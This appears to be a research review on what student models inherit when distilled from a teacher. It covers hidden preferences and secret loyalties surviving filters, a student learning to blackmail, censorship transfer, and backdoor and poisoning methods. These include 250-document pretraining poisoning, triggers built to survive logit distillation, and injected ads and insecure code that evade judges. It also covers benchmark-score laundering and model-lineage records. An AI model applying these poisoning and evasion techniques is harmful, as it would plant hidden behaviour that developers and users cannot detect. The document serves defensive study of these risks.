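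The negative-emotion experiment tested how far stricter filtering can help. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound distressed when told it is wrong, taught the Qwen base model. One filter deleted 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, and the student then averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Combining several judges nearly doubled the deletions, but the average fell only to 0.63, and that difference is within the variation between training runs. Both students scored higher than one taught by Llama 3.1 70B. The inherited trait was mild and mostly scored 1 or 2, with an occasional outburst such as "I am losing my mind".

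In Conmy's experiment the teacher did affect negative emotion, whereas in Google DeepMind's study it hardly mattered. Conmy chose a teacher known for the trait, which would make an effect easier to see. Conmy also checked whether Qwen had simply learned to identify as Gemma and then copied Gemma's known behaviour. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped Qwen from identifying as Gemma but left it just as negative.

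*Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers to open-ended questions, and that researchers may be tempted to focus on the traits that transferred. Conmy moved on to Nemotron after blackmail failed to pass to Qwen, so 26% is not typical of an arbitrary pair of models. But Conmy reported the failures, and the comparison between deletion and replacement doesn't depend on how typical the student is.

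### Hidden preferences that survive filtering

Filtering should be hardest when someone has deliberately hidden a trait in the data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer* because they were concerned about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance a particular actor's interests. Their teachers, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1, had a concealed liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and wrote short answers to everyday instructions. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the subject the teacher liked. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B.

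Each student then answered 50 differently worded questions asking it to name its favourite. In nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject, the student named the teacher's subject much more often than one trained on clean answers, which almost never did. In one exception, GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective data in favour of Stalin, possibly because its training made it resist the role.

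The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In a later test, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of answers after training on one dataset, but named Catholicism in only 12% after training on another. Gemma 4 12B showed the reverse with the same two datasets, naming Reagan in 6% of answers and Catholicism in 38%. A developer who found that one preference hadn't passed to a student could therefore conclude little about whether another would.

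Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data. One was a control that deleted a random tenth of the answers. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, two used a language model as a judge, and one had a different model paraphrase every answer. Four searched for outliers in a numerical representation of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on examples of the poisoned data. Some were unrealistically strong. For instance, the better-informed judge was given a description of how the attack worked and which subject it favoured.

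The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after training on Gemma's answers.

| Subject | Random tenth deleted (control) | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the others between 34% and 56%. No word-frequency filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which they flag clean ones. The informed judge found every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the filters were not badly built.

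Paraphrasing worked better than filtering in this student, but it changes only the teacher's wording and keeps its selection of content. Replacing the answer with a new one from another model discards both.

The share of poisoned data mattered more than the amount: 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues had earlier found that a small fixed number of examples was enough regardless of dataset size. A reader's comment on the follow-up post by Draganov and colleagues, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), offers a plausible reason. Clean answers counteract a general liking for Catholicism because they are examples of answering without it. But they never contain a rare trigger, so training on them doesn't change what the model does when the trigger appears.

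Mixing a teacher's answers with other data should therefore weaken a broad bias, but *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. Training on one poisoned dataset left a model's rate of misaligned responses about where it was before, at 7%. When the same kind of examples made up only a fifth of the dataset and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%, though only under the system prompt that accompanied the poisoned examples. A developer who checks a teacher's answers in isolation could find them harmless and then cause misalignment by adding clean data.

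### What did the filters miss?

Draganov and colleagues don't know what carries the preference, and they write in a follow-up post that they can't identify the poison in a dataset even when they know its target. They tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors, which Blank and colleagues had used to explain subliminal learning between copies of one model. The resulting text was often openly favourable to the target but changed the students less. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn the same common associations during pretraining, so subtle choices of wording and framing can carry the same meaning for a student from another family.

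Conmy doubts that the filters removed all the ordinary associations. Early work by Blank and Bhatia suggests that the filters may have missed links such as those between London and rain, or between Britain and fish and chips. If so, the students were learning from hints that a person could in principle read, and a better filter might catch them. But a judge that reads one answer at a time will tend to pass an answer about rainy weather, because such answers are informative only when they are slightly too common across thousands of examples.

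Rosser and colleagues searched the Phantom Transfer data for the responsible examples. Their method, GradDiff, identified the hidden preference without being given the subject in advance. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), the themes it picked out were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. A language model wrote that summary, so its details need more caution than figures taken from the study itself. The themes support Conmy's doubt, because all four are recognisably associated with the hidden subjects.

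Rosser and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which examples to replace. Barlark reports that a student trained on the poisoned data named the hidden subject in 63% of answers. Replacing 1% of the poisoned examples with clean answers to the same prompts lowered this to 31% when a new method, SwapMagic, chose the examples. The rate was 37% with MAGIC, an existing method for estimating each example's influence, 54% with a language-model judge, and 61% with random choice. Replacement generally worked better than deletion here too, although some of the benefit came from adding clean data.

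The setting was unusually favourable. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, so the experiment didn't test transfer between families. Every poisoned answer also had a clean counterpart to replace it. The methods were slow and expensive, and Barlark reports that early attempts in more realistic settings gave negative results, so a developer can't yet rely on them to clean up a real teacher's answers.

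### A censored teacher whose student answered freely

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no transfer of censorship in a setting close to commercial practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial reasoning tasks. They work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells models of this kind, and their article advertises the resulting model's accuracy and low cost. CTGT therefore benefits if customers believe that Chinese teacher models are safe to use. However, it released its test questions, code and models for others to check, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI Models Can Be Undone, New Research Shows* reports that the working theory had been that some censorship would transfer.

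Each of the test's 152 pairs of questions matches a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the killings at Tiananmen and at Gwangju in South Korea. DeepSeek attributed the famine of the Great Leap Forward to weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll, but its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and estimated the number of dead. Four language models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores for the 76 pairs on core political subjects.

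| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

The other 76 pairs concern politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at rural Chinese banks. With these pairs included, DeepSeek's gap was 32.0 points, and the three GPT-OSS models had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

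The model in the last row was trained on its own corrected attempts and did as well on the financial tasks as the one trained on DeepSeek's answers. For these tasks, the company could have avoided the outside teacher. The comparison also suggests that DeepSeek's answers may not have changed the student much, in which case they would have been less likely to change its politics.

### Why censorship passed in one case and not the other

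Conmy's student model learned to deny facts about China even though its training data almost never mentioned China. CTGT's student model learned from a heavily censored model but remained as open as before. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

The range of prompts is a promising explanation. Olmo's prompts covered general conversation, role-play and safety, among other things, while CTGT's covered one professional skill. A calculation of bond yields leaves a teacher little room to express a political attitude. The results in Phantom Transfer fit this pattern. Training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts led Gemma 3 to name Catholicism more than half the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open prompts left it below 20%. If this explanation is right, the company with the billing software faces less risk, because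 its teacher would mostly write small code changes. But narrow data is not always safe. Lists of numbers carried a liking for owls between copies of one model, and a coding agent makes choices that a calculation does not involve, such as whether to delete a file or ask first. Phantom Transfer did not test coding.

Earlier training might also protect a student. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned to behave as an assistant, and it answered political questions openly before it was trained on any of DeepSeek's text. Llama 3.2 3B was a base model, with no settled way of answering such questions. But assistant training does not always protect a student. Nemotron had been through chat training and still learned to blackmail, and Phantom Transfer worked on finished assistants such as GPT-4.1. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that a Qwen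 teacher that rationalised breaking rules passed this habit to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama-based reasoning model, both already trained as assistants. Earlier training may protect a student only where the student has already learned a firm response, which would explain CTGT's result.

The measurements also differ, since Conmy counted denied facts while CTGT compared answers about China with answers about similar events elsewhere. A small model that had become less truthful about everything would score badly on Conmy's test without being politically biased, so some of Llama's 35% may not be censorship. CTGT's method subtracts such a general decline. But the subtraction can't have hidden transfer in CTGT's own student, whose score on the sensitive questions alone did not rise either.

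The evidence can't separate these explanations, because nobody has yet trained GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to Olmo's broad prompts, or Llama on Qwen's answers to financial tasks. The two students also differ fortyfold in size and had different teachers. CTGT's result is good evidence that a student can learn a narrow task without inheriting this form of censorship, but it covers only one trait. In the Phantom Transfer tests, a student could acquire one preference almost completely and another barely at all, so a student that has not inherited DeepSeek's politics may still have inherited something else.

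## Can tampering with a teacher reach the student?

DeepSeek's censorship and Gemma's blackmail were easy to see once a researcher ran the right test. Someone who tampers with a teacher would usually prefer a backdoor, which is harder to find. To harm a developer who distils from the teacher, the attacker has to alter the teacher in a way that survives distillation.

### Where someone could alter a teacher

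Training data is the most accessible place to tamper with a teacher, because much of it comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

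Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough to poison a base model. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference to a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that produces an assistant, and in a separate experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. So 250 documents may not be enough to poison a finished teacher.

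An insider could also interfere with the training run. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024). It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that they had altered a project's code because of a grievance over resources (TechNode, 2024). The intern denied this and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. ByteDance says its large models were unaffected. The case is evidence that insiders can get access to training runs, but because the alleged aim was disruption, it isn't evidence that they can give a model hidden behaviour.

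Anyone with write access to a teacher's stored weights can change them after training. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers implanted backdoors by weight poisoning and by model editing, which changes selected weights directly. A file signature can expose such a change only if the developer signed the file before the change was made.

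Copies on sharing sites carry a similar risk. Programs often fetch a model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, using the owner's name and the model's name. If the owner leaves, someone else may be able to register the abandoned name and put a different model under it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. SC Media reports that the team took over some abandoned names to show that an attacker could deliver malicious code this way, and found orphaned models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. Google now scans for deleted authors every day. Although the demonstration used malicious code, an attacker could substitute a backdoored teacher in the same way.

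A teacher behind an API can start to behave differently even if nobody changes its weights. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began giving answers about "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change that bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company's statement, which VentureBeat quotes, describes a change to the system prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. A similar change to an API would affect any training data a developer collected through it before the provider noticed.

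The server may not run the model that the customer is paying for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to leading models. They found 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly through Google's API, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Fingerprints are probabilistic and can't prove which model answered. Still, a developer who distilled through such a service could have training data from a different model than the one described in the teacher's documentation.

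### Triggers that vanish and triggers that survive

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing backdoors survive logit distillation. The teachers were six Llama 2 models that had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the student was a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B. The distillation data came from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions.

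The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 1.3% to 4.3% of those without it. Five of the six teachers are weak evidence that backdoors don't transfer, because their own backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time. The sixth is stronger evidence, because it complied with 93% of triggered requests and its student complied with 2%.

An attacker normally picks a rare trigger so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident. The triggers therefore hardly ever appeared in Alpaca, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. De Muri and colleagues then designed triggers with the student's likely training data in mind. The teacher's answers during distillation still looked normal, but its probabilities on ordinary text contained faint traces of the backdoor. With these triggers, the attack's success rate in students reached about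 60%.

The next table gives their results for other pairs of models. In half the tests the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests, and in the rest it was answering in French.

| Teacher and student | Hidden behaviour | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful compliance | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
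| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful compliance | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful compliance | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

A student has a working backdoor only if the last two columns differ by a large amount. The Mistral student became less safe in general but didn't inherit the backdoor for harmful requests, since the trigger made no difference. The Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but it also complied with 45.3% without it, so the backdoor explains only part of the higher figure. The French results show the backdoor much more clearly, and the highest of them came from a teacher and student made by different companies.

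These results assume that the attacker controls the teacher's training and can guess which prompts the developer will use for distillation, and that the developer trains on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with 7.8% of triggered requests when the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca, and with 59.9% when the attacker had prepared for three datasets including ShareGPT. An exact guess wasn't always necessary, because datasets in the same language share much of their vocabulary.

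The company with the billing software would write its prompts from a private codebase that outsiders can't see. That would make the attack harder, although the attacker could still prepare for public code and hope that the private code is similar enough.

### Text and probabilities

The refusal backdoor that passed to a Gemma student through logits was part of a larger comparison by Mansurov and colleagues in October 2026, which used the same type of trigger as De Muri and colleagues. Students trained on either number lists or answers to everyday instructions, and learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities, which made four channels. The researchers also passed knowledge of GPQA, the graduate science test, through these channels. The table averages results from four students in the Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

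| Training | GPQA score | Refusals when the trigger is present | Highest refusal rate in any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Text, number lists | 29.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Text, everyday answers | 31.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Probabilities, number lists | 28.2% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Probabilities, everyday answers | 31.1% | 57.5% | 85.5% |

The backdoor reached the students almost entirely through probabilities on everyday answers, while the test knowledge passed through text as well.

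A made-up example shows why text carries so little of a backdoor. Suppose a clean teacher starts an ordinary answer with a refusal once in a million times, and the backdoor raises this to once in 10,000 even without the trigger. If the teacher writes 3,000 answers, they will contain about 0.3 extra refusals on average, and there is roughly a 74% chance that they contain no refusals. A student trained on the text would then have no refusals to copy. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities receives the raised refusal probability in all 3,000 answers. It can also learn which prompts raise that probability most, and those may be the ones that partly resemble the trigger.

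Subliminal learning shows that faint signals can pass from teacher to student through text. In that case, the teacher's general liking for owls slightly alters its choice of numbers throughout the data. A backdoor, by contrast, alters the teacher's choices mainly when the trigger is present, so text without the trigger is close to what a clean teacher would write.

The two studies found different results for ordinary triggers. De Muri and colleagues found almost no transfer through probabilities, while Mansurov and colleagues found refusal rates between 6.5% and 46% using probabilities on everyday answers. This may be because refusing is easier to teach than complying with harmful requests, which goes against the student's safety training. Most of De Muri and colleagues' ordinary backdoors were also weaker in the teacher. A developer shouldn't assume that logit distillation removes a backdoor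 just because its trigger is rare.

The way researchers count refusals also affects the result. Mansurov and colleagues' student models usually worded their refusals differently from the teacher. When the researchers counted only answers containing the teacher's exact sentence, every student scored zero, including the one that a language-model judge had scored at 85.5%.

### When the text does show the behaviour

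Text is a weak channel for a backdoor only if the prompts don't contain the trigger. Sumit and colleagues studied the case where an attacker has also planted some prompts containing the trigger in the developer's collection. They used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended with the trigger, and teachers that had learned to refuse prompts containing it.

The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, refused 62% of triggered requests after learning from the teacher's text alone, and 95% after learning from both text and probabilities. Another student trained without a teacher on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the clean ones and the refusal after the triggered ones, and refused only about 10% of triggered requests. The researchers suspect that a small student can fit a teacher's text more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn from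 the few poisoned examples.

Even without a backdoored teacher, the Llama and Gemma students refused between 87% and 93% of triggered requests, because they learned the backdoor directly from the 150 poisoned examples. A developer could therefore choose a teacher with no backdoor and still end up with a backdoored student if an attacker had supplied some of the prompts and answers.

Sumit and colleagues found no transfer in any family when none of the prompts contained the trigger, even when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. But they counted only the exact refusal sentence, so they could have missed paraphrased refusals like those Mansurov and colleagues found.

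The student's backdoor can also depend more on the trigger's position than the teacher's does. Gemma teachers that had learned a trigger at the end of a request also responded 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students responded 85% to 88% of the time when it was at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. A developer who knew the trigger but tried it only in the middle of a request could wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor.

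An attacker can tie the behaviour to a common task instead of a rare trigger. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model advertise a fictional shop whenever it summarised a product review. They assumed that the attacker could contribute some of the teacher's fine-tuning data, perhaps as a paid contractor, but knew nothing about the design of the teacher or the student. With 25 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the teacher inserted the advertisement in 69.4% of review summaries and in none of its answers on other tasks.

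After learning from the teacher's text, the student inserted the advertisement in 76.9% of summaries. This rate is slightly higher than the teacher's, but the three training runs varied enough that the difference may be chance. Learning from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text raised the students' rates by no more than 4%. Text worked nearly as well here because the distillation data included review summaries, so the student could read the advertisements.

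In another version, the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. That difference is too large to attribute to variation between runs, so a test of the teacher can understate the problem in the student.

The same method worked for insecure code, such as password generators with too little randomness and imports of an unverified library. This threatens the billing company more directly than a rare trigger does, because its teacher would write code all day. The company could in principle spot a strange import by reading the data, but Chaudhari and colleagues found that a filter for unusual text, several bias detectors and language-model judges were not enough to stop the attack.

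### Why inflated test scores pass to the student

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed in *Data Laundering* that a student can inherit a teacher's falsely high test score. They trained a tiny two-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the answers to GPQA's hardest questions. They then distilled it into another two-layer model by training that model to match its probabilities on questions from medical entrance exams. The student scored 74% on GPQA. The same kind of model scored 26% without the contaminated teacher, about what guessing gives. A model that small can't have learned graduate science from the medical questions, so the score must have come from the teacher.

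The effect was much weaker in larger and more modern models. A Llama student with three billion parameters reached 39%.

Training a teacher on a test can change how it represents the subject and how it chooses between answers. These changes don't depend on a trigger, so they can affect its output on many other inputs. A student that learns to imitate that output may acquire some of the same changes. This explanation is plausible for written answers, but nobody has established how a student, especially one of a different size from the teacher, acquires knowledge of a science test from lists of numbers.

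The evidence from number lists is also weaker than it first looks. In a control experiment by Mansurov and colleagues on the smallest Qwen model, number lists from a clean teacher raised the GPQA score by 2.0 points, while lists from the contaminated teacher raised it by 3.5, a difference of 1.5 points, or three questions.

The results on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, are clearer. After learning from everyday answers, the student scored 57.3% if its teacher had trained on ARC questions and 49.2% if its teacher was clean. After learning from number lists, it scored 56.3% and 47.4% respectively. But the ARC questions used to train the teacher were separate from those in the test, so some of the gain may be a real improvement in answering school science questions.

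Private tests that the teacher can't have seen are more reliable than public ones. The billing company could write its own from recent changes to its codebase, and ignore any gain that appears only on public tests.

### What distillation can leave behind

A student doesn't inherit everything in its teacher's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose a capability, such as knowledge of how to make weapons. Unlearning usually hides the capability without removing it, so a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

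Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. They distilled this model into a student that started from random weights. The student learned English, but when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than the teacher. In some tests it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. The researchers found a similar effect when they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

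Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate one that had never seen Korean until their outputs were nearly identical, but fine-tuning still restored its Korean quickly. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. The bilingual model's original weights still held its Korean ability, and the outputs used for training did not pass that ability to the new student.

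These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which is how a backdoor passes most easily. The difference is probably that unlearning deliberately makes the teacher's probabilities uninformative about the unwanted subject, and nobody has done this to a backdoored teacher. Unlearning also requires examples of what to remove, so a developer can't use it against a backdoor whose behaviour is unknown.

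Distilling into a student with random weights means training a whole model again, whereas most developers start with a pretrained student. To use less computation, Lee and colleagues partly scrambled the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then distilled the intact unlearned model into that copy. The strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data did, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. When they tried a milder version on Gemma 2 2B, dangerous knowledge was harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.9% on average. They attribute the drop to too little training after the scrambling.

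### Do the results hold for larger models?

The largest model in these poisoning and backdoor experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most students have fewer than five billion. The billing company plans to train a student with 32 billion, and its teacher would be even larger.

The 250-document result has the best evidence of holding for larger models, because the number of documents needed stayed the same while the models grew about twentyfold. It may hold beyond 13 billion parameters, but the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and a more complex behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors in larger models were more likely to persist through safety training.

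The effect of the student's size on what it inherits is less clear. In the October 2026 comparison, the larger student in each family inherited much more of the backdoor than the smaller one. But the larger student was also the same size as the teacher and started from the same base model, so either size or shared weights could explain the gap. Most of these figures also come from a single training run.

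The general pattern is more likely than the percentages to hold for larger models. A larger student still can't imitate a behaviour that leaves no trace in its training data, so a rare backdoor should still be unlikely to spread through text that doesn't contain the trigger. But a more capable student might learn from fainter traces, and nobody has measured this in models of the size that companies now distil.

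The behaviours in these backdoor tests were also simple, such as refusing, switching to French or complying with a harmful request. For a coding agent, the more worrying case is a teacher that inserts a security flaw only in certain projects, or one that is secretly loyal to a particular company. An ordinary file name or customer name could trigger either behaviour, with no need for an odd string. If the distilling company's own code contained that name, the teacher could write the flaw into the training data, and the student could then learn it from text alone.

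## How much of a teacher's history can be read from published records?

A developer can read what others have published about a teacher before testing anything. This may be only a few pages if the model is closed. A well-documented open model has far more, but the developer has to collect it from the papers, web pages and code of hundreds of other models and datasets.

### What each kind of document leaves out

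A model card is a short document, usually on the model's download page, that covers what the model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. It often names training datasets without explaining how they were made. A dataset card provides some of this information by listing one dataset's sources and describing how its creators processed it. But the creators can't know which models will later train on the dataset, or which version those models will use.

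Technical reports usually give the fullest account of a model's training stages. But Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that a report may describe the whole process without naming the exact dataset versions, which appear only in the code. Developers of closed models often publish a system card, which focuses on safety tests and safeguards and usually describes the training data in a few general sentences.

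A reader may need several of these documents to trace one link between two models. The model card for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as a source. According to FineMath's card, its developers used a classifier to help choose the pages. The classifier's card says that its developers trained it on ratings that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave for how educational each page was. Meta's model therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although SmolLM3's card doesn't mention it.

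### Bills of materials

Unlike cards, which people write for other people, a bill of materials is a structured list that software can also read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) recounts that manufacturers first used such lists for the parts in a product, and software companies later adopted them to track the components in their programs. Two common formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If every developer filled in these fields, a program could trace a teacher's ancestry from one file to the next.

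A valid SPDX file can contain nothing about how the developer trained the model, though. *informationAboutTraining* is a single free-text field that can hold anything from the data sources to the training algorithm, and *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists it as optional. SPDX's *AI* profile does require a licence for every model.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few developers use bills of materials for AI, partly because keeping them up to date takes a lot of manual work. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tests how complete these files would be if a program generated them from existing web pages. The study ran OWASP's tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects what it can find about a model, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100.

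| Information | Share of files that include it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Nearly every file also had a description of the model, but only 211 of these descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

The training information field was empty in every file, probably as much because of the tool as because of the web pages. The intended use field was also empty in every file, although intended use is one of the main subjects of a model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so a person reading the same pages would probably learn more.

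The score is a poor guide to a teacher's history. Every file got 20 points for having the basic structure of a CycloneDX file, and the lowest score was 46.6. Many of the 269 files that shared the top score of 68.7 were for redistributed or compressed copies of well-known models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a copy has the original developer's weights.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a longer list of what these files should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks for a hash of the model file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It also asks for the model's lineage, such as models used for distillation, and for how the developer created any synthetic data. Anyone writing a record who doesn't know a model's version or hash should write "unknown", so that readers can tell it wasn't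 left out by mistake.

The list is voluntary. It puts lineage inside a general description of the model, alongside its abilities and limitations, so a developer could follow the list and still cover lineage in one vague sentence. Unless someone can check the entries, a reader has to take the author's word for them. Signatures can show who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true.

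### How ModSleuth traces a model's ancestors

In June 2026, Adhikesaven and colleagues described ModSleuth, a system they built to read this scattered documentation automatically. It runs in stages on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

1. It gathers a model's official documents, including reports, cards, code and blog posts.
2. It notes every model or dataset they mention and works out which release each name refers to. "Olmo 3 32B", for example, could mean any of several sets of weights. If the documents don't settle the question, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer name.
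3. It links each item to the model it influenced, with a description of its role and excerpts from the documents as evidence. It rejects links without evidence, and when documents contradict each other it sends the case for a further check and, if necessary, to a person.
4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found.

The researchers had no complete list of any model's dependencies to check the results against. They tried to make one by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still hadn't found every dependency. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence for each link, search the web for confirmation and mark the link as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same for the wider graph. Claude models did both the tracing and the checking, and the researchers acknowledge that the two stages could share biases. The check also can't measure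 how many links ModSleuth missed.

The study covered four well-documented releases: Ai2's Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for writing research reports. ModSleuth found 2,526 artifacts (1,443 datasets and 1,083 models) and 9,112 links between them. Most of these links concern relatives such as earlier models in the same family. There were 1,654 verified links upstream of the four releases.

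| Model | Recorded ancestors | Longest recorded chain |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | 181 | 4 hops |
| Olmo 3 Think | 329 | 8 hops |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409 | 8 hops |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 465 | 5 hops |
| SmolLM3 Base | 78 | 3 hops |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 hops |

Olmo 3 Instruct has more than twice as many recorded ancestors as its base model, so more than half of them entered after pretraining. A developer who read only about pretraining would miss these.

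For each of the four releases, 75% to 82% of the verified links led to another organisation's work. Olmo 3 had 90 links to outside models and 13 to Ai2's own, so even a developer as open as Ai2 can't document most of its model's ancestry first-hand.

Only 28 of the 1,654 links were cases where one model's weights came from another's. In another 350, one model generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data for another. A model that only filtered data leaves little or no trace in the weights of the model trained on that data, so tests that infer ancestry from the finished model would probably miss it.

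A developer without ModSleuth can still learn a lot by asking a general-purpose model. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 Pro recovered 314 verified links across the four releases, compared with 1,060 for ModSleuth on the most comparable measure. For DR Tulu, the smallest of the four graphs, GPT-5.5 Pro recovered 46 links and ModSleuth recovered 44. ModSleuth's advantage came mainly from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have much longer training pipelines.

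### Links that appear only in code

Training code was the only source of evidence for 23.5% of the links in ModSleuth's graph, so a developer who read every Hugging Face card and technical report but skipped the code would miss those links. Technical reports were the only source for 30.5% of the links, and Hugging Face cards were the only source for 7.3%.

The Olmo 3 paper describes its preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) only in general terms. The training script for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model lists the data files, and their names show that some of the pairs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Nvidia's published training mixture for Nemotron 3 Super has placeholders for two outside datasets, which users have to fetch with a separate script, so the published mixture alone does not show everything the model trained on.

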